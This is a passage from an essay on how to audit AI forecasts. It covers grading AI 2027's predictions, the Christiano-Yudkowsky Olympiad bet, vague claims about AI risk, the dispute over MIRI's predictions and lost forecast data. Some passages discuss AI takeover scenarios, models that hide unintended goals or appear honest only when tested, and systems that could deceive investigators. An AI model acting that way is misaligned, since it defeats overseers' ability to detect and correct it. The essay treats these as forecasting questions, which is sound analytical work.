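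The published story also stops before its most important safety claim. After ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo added a note to *What 2026 looks like* saying that in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over. He wanted this on record because readers who thought advanced AI was more than 20 years away had told him the story seemed about right. Somebody who expected the same progress but no takeover could have written the same five-year story, so its success up to 2026 can't show whether the takeover prediction is right.

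### How AI 2027 did in its first year

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and contains many more numbers. Ten months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They expressed the quantitative results as a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that events matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario's leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value around October, after about six months, which is a third of the predicted pace on a simple count of months.

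OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly at the predicted pace, though the authors thought no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Software benchmark scores fell far short of the predictions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%.

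Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power. Across all 15, the mean pace was 75% and the median was 84%. The authors preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power counted only once. This gave 58–66%, depending on the method, which they summarised as roughly 65%.

A made-up example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace and the other eight, spread over three categories, all ran at half the pace. Averaging the single predictions gives

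(7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15 ≈ 0.73

and averaging the four categories gives

(1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 ≈ 0.63

The authors chose the second method because they were mostly unsure how capable AI would become with a given amount of computing power, not how much computing power companies would have. That reason is sensible, and the method produced the less flattering figure. Still, they could have avoided the choice by publishing the weights with the scenario in 2025.

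The difference also affects the dates people take from the grading. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By the same arithmetic, at 84% it would happen between about May 2027 and July 2028. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and their adjusted estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

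Two of the inputs are less reliable than the multipliers suggest. One is METR's measure of the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as a central path in the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the published graph, which contained an error. An auditor of registered forecasts should use the published line because readers saw it, though the corrected path is better evidence of whether the model worked.

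Progress was also behind the scenario on how much AI speeds up software work in AI research, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been at the start of 2025. Their estimate for the end of the year was close to what they had originally assumed for the beginning. A reader pointed out that good data on this are very rare, and that a METR trial had shown people's own reports of the speed-up to be unreliable.

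### The parts of AI 2027 about alignment

The authors considered most of their qualitative predictions on pace, but readers objected that some were too vague to grade. The authors had graded the gap between the leading companies without naming one, and a reader asked which real company was supposed to be in the lead. The same reader had taken "frequently updated" models to mean models retrained daily or weekly, and thought the authors should have defined the term.

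The alignment predictions were harder to grade than the ones about products. Some described what companies already did, such as training a model to follow a written specification of its behaviour. The authors accepted that this had been easy to predict. Another prediction was that incidents in real use in 2025 would no longer be as extreme as those of 2023–2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. But in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

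One of *AI 2027*'s few near-term predictions about misbehaviour in real use has no result. A footnote excluded behaviour that users had deliberately prompted. Grok's behaviour was partly prompted and partly unprompted, so AI Futures Project called it a potential counterexample but left it unclear how far it should count. The footnote gives no threshold, so an outside resolver would have had to decide how much prompting was too much.

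In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain assures the government that its model has been "aligned" and will refuse malicious requests. The authors graded the nearby claims about hacking and biological weapons, but not this one. A checker could find out whether a real company gave such an assurance, or how often its model refused. Neither finding would show whether the model is committed to honesty or has only learned to appear honest when tested. OpenBrain's researchers ask this question next, but in the scenario interpretability is not yet good enough to answer it.

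The authors have changed their forecasts since publication. In April 2025 their rough median for an AI that could do all of a leading company's coding was 2028. By February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected it to take about a year to get from there to superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. In January, AI Futures Project had published a post to correct misunderstandings about these changes. Some readers had treated the scenario's dates as the authors' median forecasts, although the two never quite matched.

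*AI 2027* will get a harder test at the end of 2026, when the scenario has its leading company at $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation, with its software research going 1.9 times as fast with AI's help. The authors doubt that even these results will let anyone tell with much confidence whether the rapid phase will begin in 2027.

### The Olympiad bet

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own scenarios, but in a bet the other side has a reason to check the result. In 2021 the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI would improve fairly smoothly or in sudden jumps. They looked for a near-term event that they gave different probabilities, and found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians.

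*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would reach gold-medal level in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those contests. The terms included a rule for deciding in advance which problem was the hardest.

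They bet no money. The stake was "epistemic credit", meaning how much more seriously people should take the winner. Christiano measured it in bits, using the ratio of the two probabilities:

If an AI won gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

If no AI won gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

The terms of the bet were lopsided because both men thought gold was unlikely, so a failure would be only weak evidence about whose view was better. Christiano originally wrote that someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much if Yudkowsky won. A commenter thought 1.05 times was more reasonable, since neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote.

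In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced gold-level results on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), each company's system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The contest's coordinators graded Google's answers, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's at the company's request. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons with human contestants, because extra time, outside tools or a choice among many attempts can make the same problems much easier. He would not comment on any company's self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method beforehand.

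Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve Yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. This made the market easy to resolve, but traders had to guess how the two would interpret the terms. Months before the 2025 contest, traders argued about whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. Yudkowsky had said he would stand by a 16% probability that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, and that wording might have allowed it. Christiano said the AI had to exist before the contest it took. He preferred this version because nobody would then have to judge whether a model had already seen the answers, and Yudkowsky had never offered a more precise alternative. The 2025 results made the argument irrelevant, and the market resolved Yes. Christiano confirmed the result.

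Yudkowsky won the bet, but neither man had predicted the event. His 16% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's 8% gets 0.85, both much worse than a 50% forecast would have received. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament were also badly wrong about this event. Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16%, so his actual estimate may have been higher, but Christiano had suggested that he state a higher figure in advance if he wanted more credit for being right.

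### Did the gold medal settle their argument?

Christiano had said in 2022 that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden leap in AI's abilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%. By stating these changes in advance, he made it harder to dismiss the result later.

He also listed limits on what the bet could show. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a jump there would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. There was almost no past trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so they could not learn much from the result about their deeper disagreements over intelligence.

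The medal was a noisy measure even of mathematical ability. Christiano gave gold a higher probability than the hardest problem because an AI would get several attempts and one year's problems might happen to suit it. The 2025 contest was unusually favourable. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest.

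Epoch AI concluded that the medal mainly showed better reliability. The systems had one chance to submit each proof, and all five proofs were complete. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* gives the result more weight because the companies used general language models without outside tools, whereas Google's system of the previous year had been more specialised. That difference could matter a great deal for forecasts of other abilities, but the bet set no conditions on the method and would have resolved the same way for a program built only to solve Olympiad problems.

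The 2025 contest was consistent with Christiano's 4% forecast. Under his rule, the hardest problem that year was number 6, and neither company's system solved it. He lost the main bet, but his intuition that AI would take longer to solve the hardest problems than to win a medal held up in July 2025.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried to find better questions to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended and somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but saw that Yudkowsky could hardly collect his winnings until the end of the world was close. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano did not, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in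 time. The bet they could settle, on the Olympiad, was only loosely connected to what they disagreed about.

Other people have bet money on their predictions, and *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet on much the same event. A commenter worried that the winning model would have trained on very similar problems, and gave an AI that had not trained on past contest questions only a 30–35% chance of winning. A bet gives the winner a reason to collect, but both sides still have to agree on what counts as winning.

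### What twelve predictions about 2025 show

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* (2025), part of a yearly series, collected dated claims from social media, interviews and blogs. She judged 12 predictions about 2025 and marked one correct, one partly correct and ten false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. The exception was her own guess that language models would still fail at certain word puzzles that are easy for people.

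This looks like the opposite of the platform forecasts, which more often underestimated benchmark results. The difference may come from who made the predictions. Taylor collected the predictions she came across, and she notes that people who make striking claims about the next year are likely to expect a lot from AI. Her 12 cases are a good check on those claims but a poor measure of what most researchers expected.

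Only one of the 12 came with a numerical probability. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of the year his company would have AGI, which he defined as the ability to prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Both claims were clear enough for Taylor to mark them false without qualification.

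Taylor had to interpret other predictions. Dario Amodei said that within three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code. Taylor marked this "false in the relevant sense" because she did not think line count was a relevant measure. A checker who counted lines might have reached a different verdict, but would also have had to decide whose code to count.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage made the prediction closest to AI safety. He expected AI in 2025 to gain capabilities that could cause a very serious incident, with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor marked this "likely false" because there was no strong sign that it had happened. But Brundage had predicted a capability, which can exist for some time before anyone misuses it. Grading his claim properly would require tests of what the AI systems of 2025 could do.

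The one prediction she marked correct came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, who said that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks he and Brundage had used for a bet. Taylor thought AI might manage one of them. But sceptics can be as vague as enthusiasts. Taylor G. Lunt predicts that AI will not "substantially speed up" software projects by the end of 2027. He gives a more definite example when he says *AI 2027* is wrong to expect developers to make games of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027. If they need two months, its forecast will be wrong, but Lunt's broader claim could be wrong too, because two months would still be very fast.

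Matthew Barnett, another sceptic in the roundup, expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct "based on vibes" until around 2029. But he predicts that US economic growth will not exceed 15% in any year from 2025 to 2029, and that the share of Americans in the labour force will not fall by more than half. On his view, the scenario could score well for several years and still be wrong about where AI is heading. His two economic thresholds would distinguish his view from the scenario's better than most of its events so far.

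Some newer bets also name a third party to judge the result. Michael Druggan and another social media user agreed to let the mathematician Daniel Litt decide, on 31 December 2030, whether AI has produced any interesting mathematical research. The loser will pay the winner $1,000. Litt's opinion is the only criterion, but neither bettor gets to judge the result.

### When authors grade themselves

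In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), a user of LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, gave letter grades to 31 predictions about AI, politics and personal life. One was that AI would regularly fool ordinary people in a ten-minute Turing test in 2022. It got a D− rather than an F because the author thought AI had passed that point by 2025. Without its original date, the prediction would count as a success. The scale also gives an A+ to "the sun rises and the sun falls", presumably as a joke, but that prediction would raise the average as much as a correct one about AI.

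Three of the predictions for 2025 were about AI safety. One was a mass fatality that people could plausibly blame on misaligned AI. The author considered counting murders and suicides linked to delusions that chatbots had encouraged, but gave the prediction a D because they had imagined something different in 2022. An outsider might have accepted the deaths as a match for the wording, so the author's memory of the original meaning made the grade stricter.

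Another prediction was that someone who had called themselves a rationalist or an effective altruist (two movements with many members in AI safety) would commit a serious crime to halt progress at an AI company. The author graded this an A because of killings linked to a group called the Zizians. Commenters objected that the victims were a landlord, a member's parents and a border agent, and that the motives seemed unrelated to stopping AI. The author then cut the grade to D+. The third prediction, that safety research would become slightly worse despite better funding, got a C, mostly because the author wasn't sure whether the research had got better or worse.

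Readers did not get every generous grade corrected. The author had predicted that by 2023 AI could write a book with a mostly consistent plot from about a page of instructions. This prediction got an A+ because of a novella whose text was reportedly more than 95% ChatGPT's. The grade remained A+ even after a commenter replied that a person had guided the book extensively over several months, which is much more guidance than a page of instructions.

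Authors can still contribute knowledge that outsiders lack. Kokotajlo could explain that the "bureaucracies" in his 2021 story were what people now call agent frameworks, which a grader searching for the modern term would have missed. The published graph for *AI 2027* did not match its model, and the authors knew this. But the same knowledge may also lead an author to replace what a prediction said with what they now wish it had said. Kokotajlo did this jokingly in a 2025 comment, saying that his prediction of a divided internet might be "basically on track" because Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had started Truth Social. He immediately gave a counterexample, and by 2026 he was telling Collier that the prediction had failed.

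An author can reduce the problem by quoting the original sentence, saying whether the event happened and whether it happened on time, and only then explaining what they meant. Readers can then accept or reject the explanation. A letter grade combines these judgments, so a D could mean that the event came late, that only part of it happened, or that the author couldn't find out.

Many people never grade their predictions. Of the 12 predictions in Taylor's roundup, only her own and one by Jack Gallagher, on which training algorithm most developers would use, include a self-evaluation. Some of the other people may have published one elsewhere. Self-graded posts are probably a biased sample, because people who grade their own predictions are more likely to be proud of them or unusually careful about their record. Taylor has already listed claims that come due in 2026, including Musk's that AI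 will be smarter than any human at anything, so others can grade them even if the people who made them do not.

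## Which safety claims are too vague to audit?

Taylor could grade her 12 predictions because 2025 had ended and most described something she could look for. Many claims about AI safety include neither a date nor a clear event. Such claims come from people who fear AI, people who think the fear is exaggerated, and people who run AI companies.

### Five kinds of vagueness

The simplest fault is a missing deadline. In a November podcast episode, *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, Borel and Rothschild (2024) asked Kokotajlo the title's question. He gave about a 20% chance that AI would kill everyone and "something like 70 percent chance that some sort of catastrophe happens", but mentioned no date. Alexander also gives no date when he writes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that AI will exceed human intelligence "at some point".

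A deadline can also change as people repeat a claim. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but then described his claim as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. That shortens the period from ten years to a little over three. If the risk is the same every year, the implied annual chance rises from about 1% to about 3%.

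Other claims have no threshold. Gary Marcus responded to a similar warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, by writing that "Coxon is exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes this approvingly. But "soon" could mean two years or twenty. According to Alexander, the psychologist Steven Pinker said of AI in 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", but Pinker didn't say what he was measuring. A test score out of 100 can't grow exponentially for long, while the length of the tasks that AI can complete might, so his claim could be right by the first measure and wrong by the second for the same models.

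A claim with a clear deadline and probability is still hard to audit if its key term is disputed. In 2024 more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) agreed with the forecast in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but only because the question defines parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought that such performance would be little evidence of whether AI could replace workers, let alone threaten humanity. "AGI" is also disputed, and so is "aligned", since a system that does what its developers intend may not do what its users intend.

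Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is a normal technology also fits many possible outcomes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they wrote that even electricity and the internet "are 'normal' in our conception". Their 2026 essay *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* describes their position as the view that AI will "only" be as impactful as the industrial revolution. The industrial revolution changed how most people live and work, so almost any future short of an AI takeover would fit that description.

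Some claims depend on a condition that may never be met. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. The title would be false if somebody built superintelligence and people survived, but Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop anyone from building it. If nobody ever does, the claim can't be tested. A condition can also be a state of mind. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, an interview published in November 2026, the technologist Ramez Naam said that he would change his preference for spreading AI widely only if he believed that a single AI model could pose "a material extinction risk". He named no observation that would persuade him.

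The last kind of claim is about a property that nobody can yet observe. In September 2026 Dario Amodei warned that within a year a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet", according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). He gave a deadline, but like Brundage he described a capability, and nobody can test it on the real internet. Success on a simulated network would be some evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject many warnings of this kind, consider the wording somewhat hyperbolic but think the possibility deserves study.

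Nobody can observe permanence by a deadline, either. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, according to figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Even if AI systems took control of every government, observers would have to wait indefinitely to confirm that people would never regain it.

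Extinction is easier to define, but people can score a forecast of it only if it hasn't happened. The forecast that gave it a lower probability will therefore always score better, whatever the true risk was.

### The dispute over MIRI's predictions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has faced more criticism for uncheckable claims than most. Matthew Barnett has complained that its researchers rarely make new predictions about events before the catastrophe they expect. He believes several of them put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world pauses AI development, while his own estimate is below 20%. He argues that anyone with a theory good enough to justify such confidence should be able to use it to predict something that happens sooner.

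Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call Yudkowsky and Soares's book the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom, but say it lacks evidence for the claim in its title. The three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. Other critics of Yudkowsky say he claims to anticipate AI well while avoiding forecasts that anyone could score. He has repeatedly declined to say when he expects superintelligence.

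Yudkowsky replies that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the points along the way. MIRI's usual example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A human opponent can't predict its moves but can be almost certain of losing. Defenders of the argument add that scientists can say something about the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now, and that an atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within the hour, though nobody can say when. They say people can likewise expect to lose to a much more capable AI without knowing how or when.

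Yudkowsky also says he and Christiano would make similar short-term forecasts, because both would extend current trends. In his scenario, business carries on as usual until the world abruptly starts to end. If so, no one could tell from years of accurate forecasts which of them was right. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, thought a hundred past benchmark predictions from prominent people would supply perhaps 1% to 10% of the evidence about whose reasoning on AGI to trust. He still agreed that more stated probabilities from around 2010 would have been useful.

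The examples are sound, but in each case people have evidence about the endpoint before it arrives. Physicists know the half-life of an atom because they have watched vast numbers of identical atoms decay. Chess players have seen Stockfish win many games, and can often see its advantage grow long before checkmate. A climate model that forecasts conditions in 2100 also forecasts them for 2040 and 2070. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so MIRI has no record of similar endpoints to rely on, and it offers few intermediate forecasts.

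Flight is a better comparison for MIRI. Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds that people might one day fly, even though his designs were wrong. Human brains similarly show that intelligence is physically possible, and nothing suggests that they are the most capable minds that could exist. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't support a figure above 80%, because evidence that something is possible doesn't show how likely it is to go wrong.

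Probability theory offers a way to look for earlier evidence. If E is some event that could happen before superintelligence, a consistent person's estimates must satisfy

P(doom) = P(E) × P(doom | E) + P(not E) × P(doom | not E)

An early result can support a theory only if a different result would have weakened it. Suppose someone puts the chance of AI doom at 80%, gives some event a 50% chance, and would raise the doom estimate to 90% if the event happened. They must then lower the estimate to 70% if it doesn't happen. So if the success of language models has made MIRI's researchers more worried, the failure of language models should have made them less worried, and they could have said so in advance.

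Some steps in MIRI's case could be observed. AI systems might acquire lasting goals that their developers did not intend, hide those goals during tests, or behave well at one level of ability and badly at the next. The last step would be especially useful to test because the two sides expect different results. Critics point out that safety has improved from one generation of models to the next. MIRI's defenders reply that lessons from weak models may not carry over to the first system strong enough to take control, and that there will be only one chance to get that system right. Both sides could forecast how well a safety method from one generation will work on the next. Repeated failures would support MIRI's case, while repeated successes would weaken it, though perhaps only slightly. MIRI's researchers could say beforehand how much successes would weaken it.

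Bensinger and Yudkowsky think progress in machine learning is hard to predict. Bensinger said their views would change if someone predicted it extremely well for several years. Nobody has clearly done so yet, including the AI Digest respondents.

Sceptics' forecasts can be equally hard to test. Prakash Narayanan, a commentator on AI, told Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that he expected "way, way crazier" incidents than the Hugging Face break-in. He still put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", because he thinks competition will stop any one AI from gaining control. A series of serious incidents would therefore not change his forecast, just as a series of quiet years would not change Yudkowsky's.

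### Do probabilities of catastrophe rest on anything?

Hubinger's 10% drew much wider attention to such numbers, and in October 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor reissued their 2024 essay criticizing them. Some people who give these numbers share part of the concern. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton recently called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

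Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. One is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. They find no group of past events similar enough to AI catastrophe for this to work. Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as comparisons, but we can't infer from these how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence.

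Scientists can use a reliable model to estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts of a kind that nobody has seen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency changes with size. The unknowns in AI are about technology and politics, and no comparable model exists.

That leaves personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the same kind of speculation other people engage in.

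A strong record on other questions might show whose judgement to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores hardly punish people who overstate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never states less than 1%. If the true probabilities run evenly from 0% to 100%, the 1% floor affects only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. With a floor of ε, the number of forecasts needed to identify the better forecaster with 95% confidence is roughly

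1/ε⁴ with the log score, or 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score

For a floor of 0.01, that is a hundred million or a trillion forecasts.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. A similar calculation then gives about 100,000 questions with either score, or about 1,000 if every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%. A large project could manage the smaller number, but it would have to use rare events from many subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting those events would carry over to AI catastrophe, which is a stronger objection than the one about scoring.

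Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how officials use the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself an optimist because her figure was only 15%. They would set the limit for an optimist about a thousand times lower. They accept that AI forecasts can inform policy when they are about test results or economic effects, which people can check.

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied that the alternative to numbers is usually vaguer words, much as Carlsmith had argued. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) points out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and asks by how much. Aryeh Englander made a similar objection in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, AI Snake Oil. He asked how they can be confident that restrictions would make the risk worse if nobody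 can estimate it.

Hickman also values numbers because they show how opinion changes. In December 2021 the Metaculus community gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecast reached 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while news outlets were publishing contradictory headlines. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but it doesn't show that a 10% chance of extinction means anything, because everyone learned within weeks whether Russia would invade.

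In her best argument, she imagines two people who disagree about the risk from AI. The first puts it at one in a million and the second at 10%. The first also gives a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and the second gives it 80%. She suggests that if the attack happens, the first might raise their estimate of AI risk to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%. The attack would surprise only the first person, so it should change that person's mind much more.

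The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, gives an overall chance of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Someone who starts at one in a million and gives the attack a 1% chance can move to one in 10,000 at most after it happens. This supports Hickman's case in a way she may not have intended, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if the person had said only "negligible" and "a bit more worrying".

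Readers also need to know what a forecaster assumes about how people will respond to the danger. Commenters on Hanania's post suggest that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to restrict AI. If so, a 2% estimate may support regulation even though a reader takes it as an argument against it. Similarly, the risk from an asteroid that engineers were sure to deflect would be close to zero, but only if they went ahead.

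In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Dean Valentine (2026) accepts that a probability can honestly express a personal opinion. But he thinks most people are used to weather forecasts and surgical risks, so they assume that an expert's probability came from a known procedure. He compares this to a financial adviser who gives a 0.05% chance of ruin and later admits to guessing. He suggests that experts first say that no good models exist and then give the number, although he expects journalists to omit this caveat. His advice would make Hubinger's 10% less misleading, but no easier to check.

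Harford describes a more checkable approach. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, has AI systems forecast losses of different sizes, from £1 billion or 1,000 lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the chance that AI causes the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People will be able to score the forecasts of smaller losses, and Harford thinks these might indicate something about the larger ones. This resembles the method for asteroids, but large and small asteroids hit the Earth for the same physical reasons, whereas a billion-pound software failure and an AI takeover might have little in common.

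### Turning one claim into two questions

Kokotajlo's 70% chance of "some sort of catastrophe" shows what an author may have to give up for a claim to become checkable. A question writer could start by adding a size and a date:

> By the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

This leaves out any catastrophe after 2050 and, more importantly, any that kills fewer people. AI systems might take permanent control without killing many people, and Kokotajlo had said the catastrophe might not involve killing everyone. His 70% estimate no longer applies either, because he gave it for a much broader event.

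The word "cause" needs work too. An AI system could help a terrorist make a virus, or it could attack people on its own. Someone interested mainly in alignment might write:

> By the end of 2050, an AI system acting against its operators' instructions will kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to a United Nations investigation.

The claim now specifies who would decide whether it came true, but it no longer covers people who use AI as a weapon, and it leaves out disasters in which a system does exactly what a careless operator asked. It could be reliably checked only if the United Nations were still functioning and a system able to deceive its operators could not deceive the investigators.

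The answer could still be more than 20 years away. The third step replaces the catastrophe with smaller events that might come first. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook supplies the threshold for one question, and Hickman's power cut is the model for the other:

Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, will an AI system acting against its operators' instructions cause at least 1,000 deaths or £1 billion of damage, according to a government investigation published by the end of 2030? In the same period, will a cyberattack carried out mostly by AI agents cut off power to at least a million people in the United States for 24 hours, according to a US government report published by the end of 2030?

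A resolver could answer both questions, with some argument over "most of the work". The second also restores the misuse that the previous version left out. But the catastrophe is missing, much as "intelligence parity" was after Metaculus replaced it with exam results.

Kokotajlo could fairly reject either answer as a test of his 70% estimate. AI systems might behave well until they were strong enough to take control, so both questions could resolve No a few years before the disaster. Two Yes answers would not prove him right either, because they would also fit the view of Prakash Narayanan, who expects serious incidents but rules out doom.

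Kokotajlo could make the questions count by stating beforehand how each answer would change his estimate. Suppose he gave the first question a 40% chance of Yes and said that a Yes would raise his 70% to 80%. A No would then have to lower it to

(0.70 − 0.40 × 0.80) / 0.60 ≈ 0.63

or 63%.

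## What happens to a forecast when its platform, benchmark or definition changes?

A forecast about AI may take years to resolve. In that time, the website that stores it can close, developers can correct or withdraw the benchmark it uses, and the people or contests named in the question can disappear. Some early forecasts about alignment are already hard to recover.

### The LessWrong forecasts of 2020

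*AGI Predictions* (2020), a post on LessWrong, asked readers how likely AGI was to cause an existential catastrophe, and how likely that would be if the alignment research community stopped work on 20 November 2020. It also asked about arms races, another AI winter (a period of reduced funding and interest) and whether most AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns by 2030. Readers answered by clicking on a scale inside the post.

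The post contained an identifier for each question but not the forecasters' answers, which a widget fetched from Elicit, a tool made by the AI lab Ought. Ought aimed to make good forecasts "incredibly easy" to produce (*Judgmental forecasting today*, 2020). Ought stored the history of each forecast, including changes and withdrawals, and let people download the data. LessWrong did not display withdrawn forecasts.

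Elicit's forecasting tool did not last. In December 2021 a LessWrong user reported that its question page was down, and by August 2022 Ought was describing Elicit as an AI research assistant. *Forecasting tools and prediction markets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the Elicit widget but says someone would need to take over support and fix its problems.

habryka (2024), in *2025 Prediction Thread*, announced a replacement that LessWrong had built, and a developer confirmed in the comments that it no longer has any link to Elicit. Anyone can query the new system for a question's forecasts, with names and dates. It can include the 2020 forecasts only if LessWrong copied them across, and the developer's comments don't settle whether it did. The individual forecasts may therefore still exist in LessWrong's database. An archived copy of the post is a poor substitute, because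 the identifiers are useless without a server that recognises them.

Readers' comments preserve a few of the numbers. When one reader looked, the three highest forecasts of catastrophe were 85%, 80% and 76%. Kokotajlo gave 53%, or 93% if the alignment community stopped work. Another user asked why he expected so much from one group, and he replied that he had answered quickly and was perhaps too optimistic about what the community would achieve. Comments like these are a biased sample because people mostly discuss the forecasts that surprise them.

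Nobody can reliably reconstruct the missing answers from the surviving ones. Four of the questions were linked by the rules of probability, so three answers should determine the fourth. One user calculated that their first three answers implied 47.6% for the fourth, but their intuitive estimate was 41%.

A public spreadsheet that collected questions from several platforms has saved some of the group's percentages. It gives 12% for an existential catastrophe before AGI, from 100 forecasts, and 29% for another AI winter before AGI, from 95. It has no names or dates, and a group average is not enough to score the people in the group. If the forecasts have an average of *m* and the outcome is *o*, then

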